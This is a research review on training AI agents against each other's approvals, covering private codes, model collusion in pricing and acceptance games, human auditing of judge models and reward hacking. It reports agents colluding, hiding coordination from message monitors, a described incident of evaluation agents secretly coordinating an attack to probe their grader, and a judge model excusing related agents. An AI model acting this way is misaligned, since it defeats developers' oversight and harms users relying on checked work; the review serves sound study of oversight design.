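There is little evidence on modern language models that train together. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found degenerate outputs and switches between languages in training runs on the negotiation game Diplomacy. Models that train alone also mix languages, so this doesn't show that talking to other models was the cause. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) reports that models playing description games can develop codes that people and outside models struggle to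 interpret. The researchers were looking for such codes, so the result shows that they are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Some agents communicate without words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model passes its internal vectors to another. A KL term keeps the second model's predictions close to those it would make from a plan in plain language, but a person still can't read the vectors. *HyLaT* (2026) trains agents together on a mixture of vectors and text, and reports that this reduces communication overhead while preserving interpretability.

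No one seems to have run a modern version of Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which two large language models train as a pair and people read their messages before and after training.

### A weaker reader can make text clearer

Training one model against another can also improve readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, despite a small KL penalty.

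They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using problems with known answers. The prover then writes solutions under instructions to be either helpful or sneaky, and its reward depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for that batch:

| Prover's role | Correct, above-average score | Wrong, above-average score | Any other solution |
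|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | + score | − score | −1 |
| Sneaky | − score | + score | −1 |

For the next round, both models start afresh, and the verifier's training data includes the latest prover's solutions.

This pair is unlikely to develop a private code. Training rewards the verifier for judging the solution correctly, not for the prover's success. And if the helpful prover started using a phrase to mean "accept this", the sneaky prover could copy it, and the verifier would learn to ignore it.

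To test readability, the team gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors became slower and less accurate over the course of training with the model trained only on correct answers. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. Sneaky solutions became harder for them to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

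The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax."

The team also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is close to learning from acceptances. They found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, though this was again a flawed pilot. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to read. The team can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but a reader as capable as the writer has less need of a clear explanation, and in many pipelines the reader and writer are the same model.

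The study also measured readability only by whether people under time pressure could spot a wrong solution to a school maths problem.

### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. A "sneaky" translator receives the correct answer and writes an argument for a different one, which gives the verifier wrong solutions to catch.

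| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the translator's benefit, because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

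A bigger gap is that they ran no human study. They report that the explanations became shorter and better structured, but they didn't measure whether people could check them more easily. The solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and on those a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. A human study would need to test whether people notice the error.

Translation has another weakness in a pipeline where a person reads the translated message but the downstream agent acts on the original. The translation may be clear and still leave out what the agent took from the original.

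### Certifying a shared vocabulary

Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing individual words before agents rely on them. Their procedure works like this:

1. Show two agents the same set of events, such as posts awaiting moderation.
2. For each event, ask both agents whether a term like "harmful" applies. They can answer yes, no or neutral, and a public log records every answer.
3. Count how often one says yes and the other says no.
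4. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction, allowing for the size of the sample.
5. Certify the term if this limit is low enough and both agents gave a definite answer often enough.
6. Allow only certified terms in important decisions, and repeat the test regularly.

The upper limit in step 4 is:

u = [c + z²/2k + z · √(c(1 − c)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here c is the observed share of contradictions, k is the number of events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Even with no contradictions, u falls below 6% only once there are 43 such events, so a rare term can fail for lack of data.

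The team tried this on two versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained to apply six moderation terms differently. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and restricting the agents to those two terms lowered their disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%.

The agents achieved this by giving up four of their six words, including "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly do without. The sample was also small. Fifty test events and two terms allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions. Certifying "high" and "risk" separately also wouldn't guarantee that two agents agree on "high-risk".

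Repeating the test helps with drift. In Schoenegger and colleagues' simulations, a change in one agent's use of a term raised disagreement from 2.2% to 4.6% when the list of certified terms stayed fixed. Retesting removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2%.

But the test compares agents only with each other. If two agents both swapped the meanings of "open" and "closed", they would never contradict each other, and both words would pass the test. Comparing their answers with a person's answers for the same museums would reveal the swap.

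## Can models that reward each other come to collude?

Two agents that have both swapped "open" and "closed" will accept each other's work because they share a mistake. Two models can also accept each other's work because doing so earns them reward. Both cases leave the same log, a wrong output followed by an acceptance, which has at least four possible explanations.

In a shared error, both models hold the same false belief, for example that a museum opens on Mondays. In mutual leniency, the agent could have found the mistake but doesn't check, because it earns its reward without checking. Tacit collusion is coordination without an agreement that benefits the parties and harms others. Here each model would judge the other leniently because of how the other would respond to strictness. In deliberate collusion, the models plan to pass each other's work.

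| Explanation | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Shared error | The agent accepts the wrong output even when it would earn a reward for finding errors |
| Mutual leniency | The agent finds the error once there is a reward for finding it |
| Tacit collusion | When an experimenter makes one model stricter, the other retaliates, and it relents when the strictness ends |
| Deliberate collusion | Messages or reasoning that state a plan, and actions that carry it out |

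Messages alone are poor evidence of collusion. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested two monitors on simulated markets. One read a single seller's messages and found no collusion in any of the 50 markets, although most had some. The other read every seller's messages and wrongly flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion. The paper's own test compares how a message's intended recipient and an uninvolved agent react to it, which can reveal a private understanding between two agents. But it did not detect collusion when two sellers colluded only because they shared a reward, the case closest to training on acceptances.

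### The acceptance game

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains an upstream model and a downstream agent together. Each receives a reward of 10 when the agent accepts an output the first time. Careful work lowers the upstream model's payoff by 3, and taking a shortcut has no effect on it. Checking lowers the agent's payoff by 2. If the agent checks an output made with a shortcut, it rejects the output, and neither model receives the 10. The table gives the upstream model's payoff first and the agent's second.

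| | Agent checks | Agent doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 7, 8 | 7, 10 |
| Shortcut | 0, −2 | 10, 10 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither model would gain by changing only its own. In both rows, the agent earns more by not checking, getting 10 instead of 8 on careful work and 10 instead of −2 on a shortcut. It therefore never checks, and the upstream model then earns 10 from a shortcut and 7 from careful work, so a shortcut with no checking is the only equilibrium.

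Training can produce this outcome even if neither model reasons about it. If the agent checks a share k of outputs, careful work gets a reward of 7 and a shortcut gets 10(1 − k) on average, so careful work gets the higher reward only while k is above 0.3. Training keeps lowering k, because checking always reduces the agent's reward. Once k falls below 0.3, training pushes the upstream model towards shortcuts too.

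This mutual leniency doesn't require the models to exchange messages, remember each other or make threats, and neither would gain by betraying the other. It does depend on a badly chosen reward. An agent that also lost reward when the finished task failed could have a reason to check the work.

Suppose an outside audit catches an accepted shortcut with probability p and fines each model 20. An unchecked shortcut then earns each of them 10 − 20p on average. If the agent isn't checking, careful work earns more than a shortcut when 7 > 10 − 20p, or p > 0.15. The agent still has no reason to check careful work, since it earns 10 if it doesn't check and 8 if it does.

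In the new equilibrium, the model works carefully and the agent accepts its work without reading it, so the agent's acceptances don't indicate quality. The shortcuts will return if the audit stops. The threshold applies to the share of shortcuts the audit catches, not the share of outputs it samples. An audit that samples a fifth of the outputs and recognises half of the shortcuts in its sample has a p of 0.10, which is below the threshold.

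### A platform, its sellers and one shopping agent

Affonso simulated a market in which interests line up in a similar way. It has one platform, six sellers of differing quality and one shopping agent that buys for everybody. In each round, the platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to sellers' bids, which products get a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how much to bid and how much to tailor its description to the agent's weaknesses.

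The agent gives each product a score:

U = 0.15 · quality − 0.30 · price + bias

The bias term adds points for things like a high rank, a badge or a tailored description. The probability of choosing a product follows the same formula as in the mock shop. The platform and the sellers learn separately, without exchanging messages, by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Affonso ran the simulation 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each, and measured the buyer's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

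| Who learns | Buyer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the two separate effects had just added together. When the platform ranks by quality, the better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, so tailoring tends to favour good products. But bad sellers can buy the top places if the platform sells them. The worst seller's share of purchases rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

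The platform's choice of how to rank sellers matters most. In a separate test with fixed rankings, sellers' learning helped buyers slightly even when bids made up two thirds of the ranking, but left them 69.2% worse off when bids alone determined it.

This counts as collusion only loosely. The sellers' profits fell too, so it didn't benefit all the parties, and no seller had to hold back to avoid a response. In addition, the shopping agent is a formula whose biases Affonso took from earlier studies and assumed to be stable.

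Affonso reports that the extra harm from joint learning falls from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7 when the agent has no biases. But an unbiased agent with the published weights would choose almost at random, because on quality and price alone those weights put the best product only about 0.05 above the worst. By the same formula, its buyers would gain about 0.14 on average, less than the 0.191 they get when everyone exploits the biased agent. The biases help buyers in the baseline because the platform puts the best product first. Much of the 37.1% is therefore the loss of a helpful ranking, and removing the biases would help buyers only if the agent also gave more weight to quality.

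### Sellers that keep prices high

Price collusion has been studied more, and it is harder to achieve because each seller gains by undercutting the others. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a market of four sellers. If all four compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. But if one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. High prices will last only if something discourages sellers from undercutting.

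Language models can come to collude without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The study tested two prompts, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. One prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. Profits were close to a monopolist's with the other, which only repeated that profit came first. A later version of the study reports that the finding held with GPT-5.2.

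Fish and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They restarted finished runs from an early round and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set higher prices. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, and these cuts faded over several rounds. Tacit collusion requires this kind of response, but the researchers observed it after price cuts that happened to occur, not after cuts they forced.

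Fear of retaliation is probably not the whole explanation. In Lee's mixed markets, once prices had settled, the seller that held the highest price responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

Lee used cheap models from four companies and measured how much of the possible gain from collusion they captured:

Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ)

Here π is the average profit, πₙ is the competitive profit and πₘ is the monopoly profit. Markets of four Claude sellers captured 79% of the gain, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. High prices therefore don't prove that collusion succeeded.

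Mixing models from different companies made no significant difference to collusion overall. Only the market with one seller from each company was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini sellers made markets more collusive.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some differences between sellers matter much more than others. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

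| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large, one small, both patient | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

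More sellers didn't always mean lower prices, since three patient models reached 36%.

The language models in these experiments adapted through the price history and notes in their prompts, and their weights didn't change. The results show that models can sustain collusion when they interact repeatedly, but not whether training on each other's reactions would produce it.

### Comparing actions with words

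Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measured collusion in groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, for instance on moving hospital patients or dividing up software tasks. The basic measure is regret, the gap between the best result the group could have achieved and the one it got:

regret = F(x*) − F(x)

F is the group's total reward, x is what the agents did and x* is the best joint choice. To find out who benefited, the team also calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action. The advantage of a suspected pair is then:

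advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the two suspects could each have gained 1 more point and the others could each have gained 4, the pair's advantage is 3. Separately, GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

The team tested 19 models. For each one, it gave two agents in a group a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only a public channel.

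| Compared with a public channel only | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

With ordinary instructions, at least nine models shifted their actions without a matching shift in their messages. Across the 19 models, the measures of actions and messages had a slightly negative correlation in both conditions (−0.24 and −0.14), so the messages were a poor guide to the actions. Some agents showed the opposite mismatch, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They planned in their messages to favour each other, then often chose ordinary actions.

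The 11 of 19 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because any rise counted, however small, and 19 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the 15 of 19 for agents told to favour each other, since at least 15 heads would come up only about 1% of the time. A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, which could help them even if they don't collude. One message published as an example from the ordinary condition is mainly an agreement to avoid duplicating work.

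Regret is also useful only with a correct statement of the group's goal. In the acceptance game, a shortcut with no checking earns the two models 20 in total, the highest sum in the table. If the developer defined the goal as total reward, the shortcut would have zero regret. Regret would reveal the problem only if F included what the person wanted.

### Agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

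Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and they wanted to find out how the automated grader worked. METR had an AI classifier tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 with interest in the grader and 21 with a wish to help or strengthen the group. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, but some knowingly risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result.

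This is strong evidence of coordination that no developer had planned. The agents stated their aims, assigned each other work and carried it out, which meets the standard for deliberate collusion. But it isn't evidence about learning from reactions, because it happened during an evaluation and METR doesn't describe any agent being rewarded because another accepted its work. METR also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

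According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, however, agents had occasionally learned during training to collaborate through improvised channels, and the training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of exercises where agents had an official collaboration tool and working together helped. Rewards therefore contributed to the coordination, but OpenAI doesn't attribute it in the report to rewards for approving another agent's output.

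METR's own investigation is a closer parallel to lenient checking. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Its reviews often favored the agent under review, and in one case it failed to state plainly that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out. A developer who uses a model to judge closely related models could get similarly charitable verdicts, even if the judge isn't rewarded for leniency.

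### Choosing a remedy

Replacing the downstream agent regularly should help most when the problem depends on a particular partner, such as a private code or an exchange of favours. It would not help in the acceptance game, because any new agent with the same reward would also skip the check. Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Lee's mixed markets were about as collusive as the others on average, and Żatuchin found that models from different companies shared a preference for model-written text. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest varying the partners' goals and information, as well as which company made them.

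A frozen judge can't learn to be lenient, but it can still miss shortcuts. Suppose it checks a share k of outputs and recognises a share d of the shortcuts it checks. The upstream model's average reward for a shortcut is then 10(1 − kd), so careful work gets a higher reward only if kd is above 0.3. A judge that checks half the outputs and recognises half the shortcuts has a kd of only 0.25. Training will also favour the shortcuts that the judge misses, which lowers d. Affonso's shopping agent never changed during the simulation, which let the platform and the sellers learn its weaknesses. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices were lower against the frozen Q-learning program than against the one that kept learning, but this is a single comparison in a very different setting.

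Telling the models not to collude is easy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

Rewards from outside the pair deal with the acceptance game most directly, because they change what pays. The audit makes the upstream model careful but leaves the agent idle. To make the agent check, the developer could pay it 30 for each shortcut it catches. Checking a shortcut would then earn the agent 28 instead of the 10 it gets for accepting one unread, a gain of 18, while checking careful work would still lose it 2. If s is the share of shortcuts, checking pays when:

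18s > 2(1 − s)

The downstream agent checks outputs when more than 10% of them are shortcuts. If the upstream model takes shortcuts less often than that, the agent stops checking and shortcuts become worthwhile again.

A developer can break this cycle by planting known errors in more than 10% of the outputs the agent receives. The agent then always has enough errors to catch, even when the upstream model is careful, provided the agent can't tell the planted errors from real work. But developers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. If both models miss another kind, someone else has to recognise it.

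## How much human judgement is still needed?

A person can still notice an error that both models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how useful that person's complaint is. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3, and had a second model damage each answer in four ways. One damaged answer gave a database command that deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. The second model also wrote the complaint a user might send after spotting the fault.

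Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve each damaged answer, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, excluding those that reflected personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each new answer had dealt with the problem.

| Problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
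|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The paper's title overstates the need for human judgement, since the larger model fixed most of the problems without help. The test on real complaints is also partly circular, because it checks whether an answer addresses the complaint, which the model had read in only one of the two conditions. Gemini's verdicts in that test also matched human checks poorly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults.

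A second result matters more to anyone who trains on acceptances. The researchers took the cases where a revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and one made without it did not, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two without seeing the complaint. With planted faults, it preferred the fixed answer 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions and 55% for Flash's. With real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. Otherwise it chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. The revisions made without the complaint had more stylistic changes, which seem to have influenced its choices.

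Flash also judged Qwen's revisions. It was right 88% of the time about faults it could fix by itself, but 72% of the time about faults it could fix only when told about them. This suggests that agents are worse at judging errors they would have overlooked.

This may explain some of the disappointing results Liu and colleagues reported for complaints as training data. In their study, a reward model preferred the complaint-aware answer to a fresh one 19% of the time without the complaint in its input and 48% of the time with it. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model on them, so they haven't shown that complaints make good training data.

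Telling the models only that an answer was wrong helped about a third as much as telling them how to fix it. An agent's retry often indicates, at most, that the answer was wrong.

### Correcting a large log with a small audit

People can't read every output, but they can read a few and use them to correct the agent's verdicts on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to do this that makes no assumptions about how the machine arrives at its judgements. For acceptances, the estimate is:

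estimate = (1/N) · Σ Aᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (Hⱼ − Aⱼ)

A is 1 if the agent accepted an output and 0 if it rejected it, and H is 1 if a person approves of the output and 0 if not. The first sum covers all N outputs in the log, and the second covers the n randomly sampled outputs that people judge in an audit. The second term measures the average difference between people's verdicts and the agent's, and adding it removes the agent's bias.

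Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for yes-or-no verdicts. When the log is much larger than the audit, the standard error is approximately:

SE = √[ a(1 − a)/N + s²/n ]

where a is the agent's acceptance rate and s² is the variance of H − A in the audit.

Suppose the agent accepted 94% of the 10,000 outputs in a log. People audit 200 of them, including 190 that the agent had accepted. In the first of two invented cases, they reject 22 of the accepted outputs and approve 4 of the rejected ones. H − A is then −1 for 22 outputs, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 174. Its mean is −18/200, or −0.09, and its variance is 26/200 − 0.09² = 0.122. The standard error is √(0.0564/10,000 + 0.122/200), or about 0.025. In the second case, people reject 5 accepted outputs and approve 1 rejected one.

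| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by people in the audit | 86% | 93% |
| Correction | −9 points | −2 points |
| Combined estimate | 85% | 92% |
| Standard error of the combined estimate | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard error of the audit alone | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |

In the first case, the developer could throw away the log and lose nothing. In the second, 200 reviews with the log are about as precise as 420 without it. Making the log ten times larger would hardly change either result, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the audit.

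The log fails in the first case even though the agent and the people agree on 87% of the outputs, because an agent that accepted everything without reading it would have agreed with them on 86%. The log's usefulness depends on how closely the agent's verdicts correlate with people's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human reviews a large log can save is roughly ρ², the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, if the method is refined to give uninformative scores less weight. ρ² is 0.09 in the first invented case and 0.56 in the second.

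They also tested the method on human ratings of machine translations. Intervals based only on a language model's scores were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between two translation systems about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined the model's scores with human ratings came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The saving in human judgements may be smaller for chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, that agreement rate would correspond to a correlation of 0.37 and save about 13% of the human judgements.

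Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a rule for planning. If a developer would need n* human reviews without any machine scores, then even an unlimited number of machine scores can't bring the requirement below:

n = n* · (1 − ρ²)

When ρ² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes at least 60 human reviews, however many machine scores are used. With 2,000 machine scores, it takes 65. The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the audit will be too small.

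### Which outputs should people check?

The correction is unbiased only if the outputs people review are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this with simulated judges that fail together, all reversing their usual relationship to the truth on about 8% of items. The estimates stayed valid because the audit was random, and poor judges only increased the number of human labels needed. The method is also designed for developers who check results as they come in and may stop as soon as the results look good, which would make ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic.

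The sample for human review has to include accepted outputs, because nobody has any other reason to look at them. Errors are more common among outputs that caused a retry or a complaint, but reviewing only those would miss most of the bad outputs in the first invented case. By the audit's figures, about 1,090 of the 9,400 accepted outputs were bad, compared with about 360 of the 600 rejected ones.

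People can still review some kinds of output more often than others, as long as the developer knows each output's chance of selection and weights the reviews to correct for it. If people review one in ten rejections and one in a hundred acceptances, each reviewed acceptance must count ten times as much as each reviewed rejection. Kim recommends more reviews where the machine predicts people's judgements poorly. In an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, the best plan uses 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second. By the same formula, sampling both groups equally would take about 101 reviews instead of 94, so a developer who prefers a simple random sample would need only about seven more.

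*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) describes a sensible compromise. The researchers had an agent label about 1,170 records, then audited a random sample of 293 records and all 35 that the agent had marked as low-confidence. They corrected every error they found, but used only the random sample to estimate the error rate in the records they hadn't read.

The audit also needs fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched the labels on 80% of a small tuning set. With the same instructions, the judge matched the labels on 51.9% of the full set.

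Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the formula treats their verdicts as the truth. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on having people compare long technical answers side by side because the task was too difficult. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026), three people judged each pair of chatbot replies. Training a reward model on unanimous verdicts seemed to achieve nothing when accuracy was measured against one randomly chosen verdict per pair, where it stayed at 59%. But on pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Dropping the disputed pairs from an audit would make the sample unrepresentative, but collecting several verdicts per output would show how much of the disagreement is between the human reviewers.

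### Why one audit isn't enough

Suppose the second invented case describes a model before a round of training and the first case describes the same model afterwards. The agent still accepts 94% of outputs. A developer who reuses the old correction of −2 points will report that people approve of 92% of outputs, when they now approve of only about 85%.

Training can cause this kind of change because it favours whatever the agent overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result reward over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while actual quality eventually falls. A consistently generous judge is less of a problem. *CogEvol* (2026) reports that a model-based reward gave web pages an average of 0.54 where people gave 0.25, and one audit can correct a gap like that if it stays the same.

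*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked the divergence during training. Each medical or science question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers. The researchers calculated what share of the newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

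With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. The judges' most common mistake was giving full credit to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

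The panel was made up of models, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Nie and colleagues used human judgements. They trained a reward model on annotators' choices between replies from Meta's chat characters, then retrained it as new batches of choices arrived in late 2024. The table shows how often each version agreed with the annotators. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

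| Reward model trained on choices up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each version of the reward model did well on the batches it had trained on and much worse on the next one. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of reading finished conversations, the September version's accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51% on later batches. The users, their topics and the chat model may all have changed between batches, so optimisation may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the developer is left with an old reward model that no longer predicts what people choose.

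The reward model for user traffic scored replies from V12, one version of the chat model, higher than those from the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep the win rate below 65%, a limit based largely on this one failure. Engagement is also only a proxy for benefit to users, since people can spend a long time with a chatbot that does them no good.

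Even a reward that people supply directly can encourage unwanted behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained heavily to attract "love" reactions received 28% more of them in a live test. It also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to send hearts when they say goodbye.

Some judges remain more reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. That is encouraging, but 100 steps may be too short a test, because Mahmoud and colleagues' model was still improving on HealthBench at step 100 even with the weak judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models for much longer and found that those trained with judges that reason before scoring kept improving according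 to a stronger judge. The stronger judge was also a model, so people might not have agreed with it.

Audits discourage shortcuts, but each training round would need a new one anyway, because nobody can tell in advance how long a judge will stay reliable. The audit can be small. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small set of trusted labels for each new model to test whether the old correction still works, and the test flagged a deliberately adversarial model. If a model fails, the developer can withhold its corrected score until people have labelled more of its outputs.

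### Where to spend people's time

Reviewing random samples is only one way to use human judgement.

| Where people's effort goes | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | The closest evidence of what the person wanted | Slow, and hard to trace to one model's output |
| Disputed cases | Many errors found per hour | Misses errors that all the models share |
| Random samples | An unbiased estimate of quality | Finds few rare errors |
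| Written standards | One piece of work guides millions of judgements | Leaves out whatever the writers didn't think of |

Random audits are a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If one output in a hundred contains such an error, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs will find two on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. It is better to review disputed cases, such as those where two agents disagree, but this will miss errors the agents agree on because they share a bias.

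Written standards seem to be the best use of human effort, but Mahmoud and colleagues show their limits. They compared the original model with one trained using the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better judge can't fix this, because the judge is already applying the rubric correctly. Someone has to read the answers without the rubric, notice what has got worse and rewrite the standard.

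A developer who can get 200 reviews per round should probably use most of them on a random sample and the rest on disputed cases, then revise the standard based on the errors found in both. Final outcomes should take priority when they arrive quickly enough. A customer's thanks should not be treated as a final outcome, since Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked agents that had charged the wrong card.

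### Tasks a program can check

People have less to do where a program can check the result. It can compare a maths answer with a known solution, run code against tests, or compare a booking database with the state it should be in. People still have to write the answer key or the tests, but the developer can reuse them every round. LRAT used an answer key to select its trajectories.

Even a few such checks can stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. These were reasoning problems with definite answers, and it's unclear whether 1% would be enough for something like medical advice.

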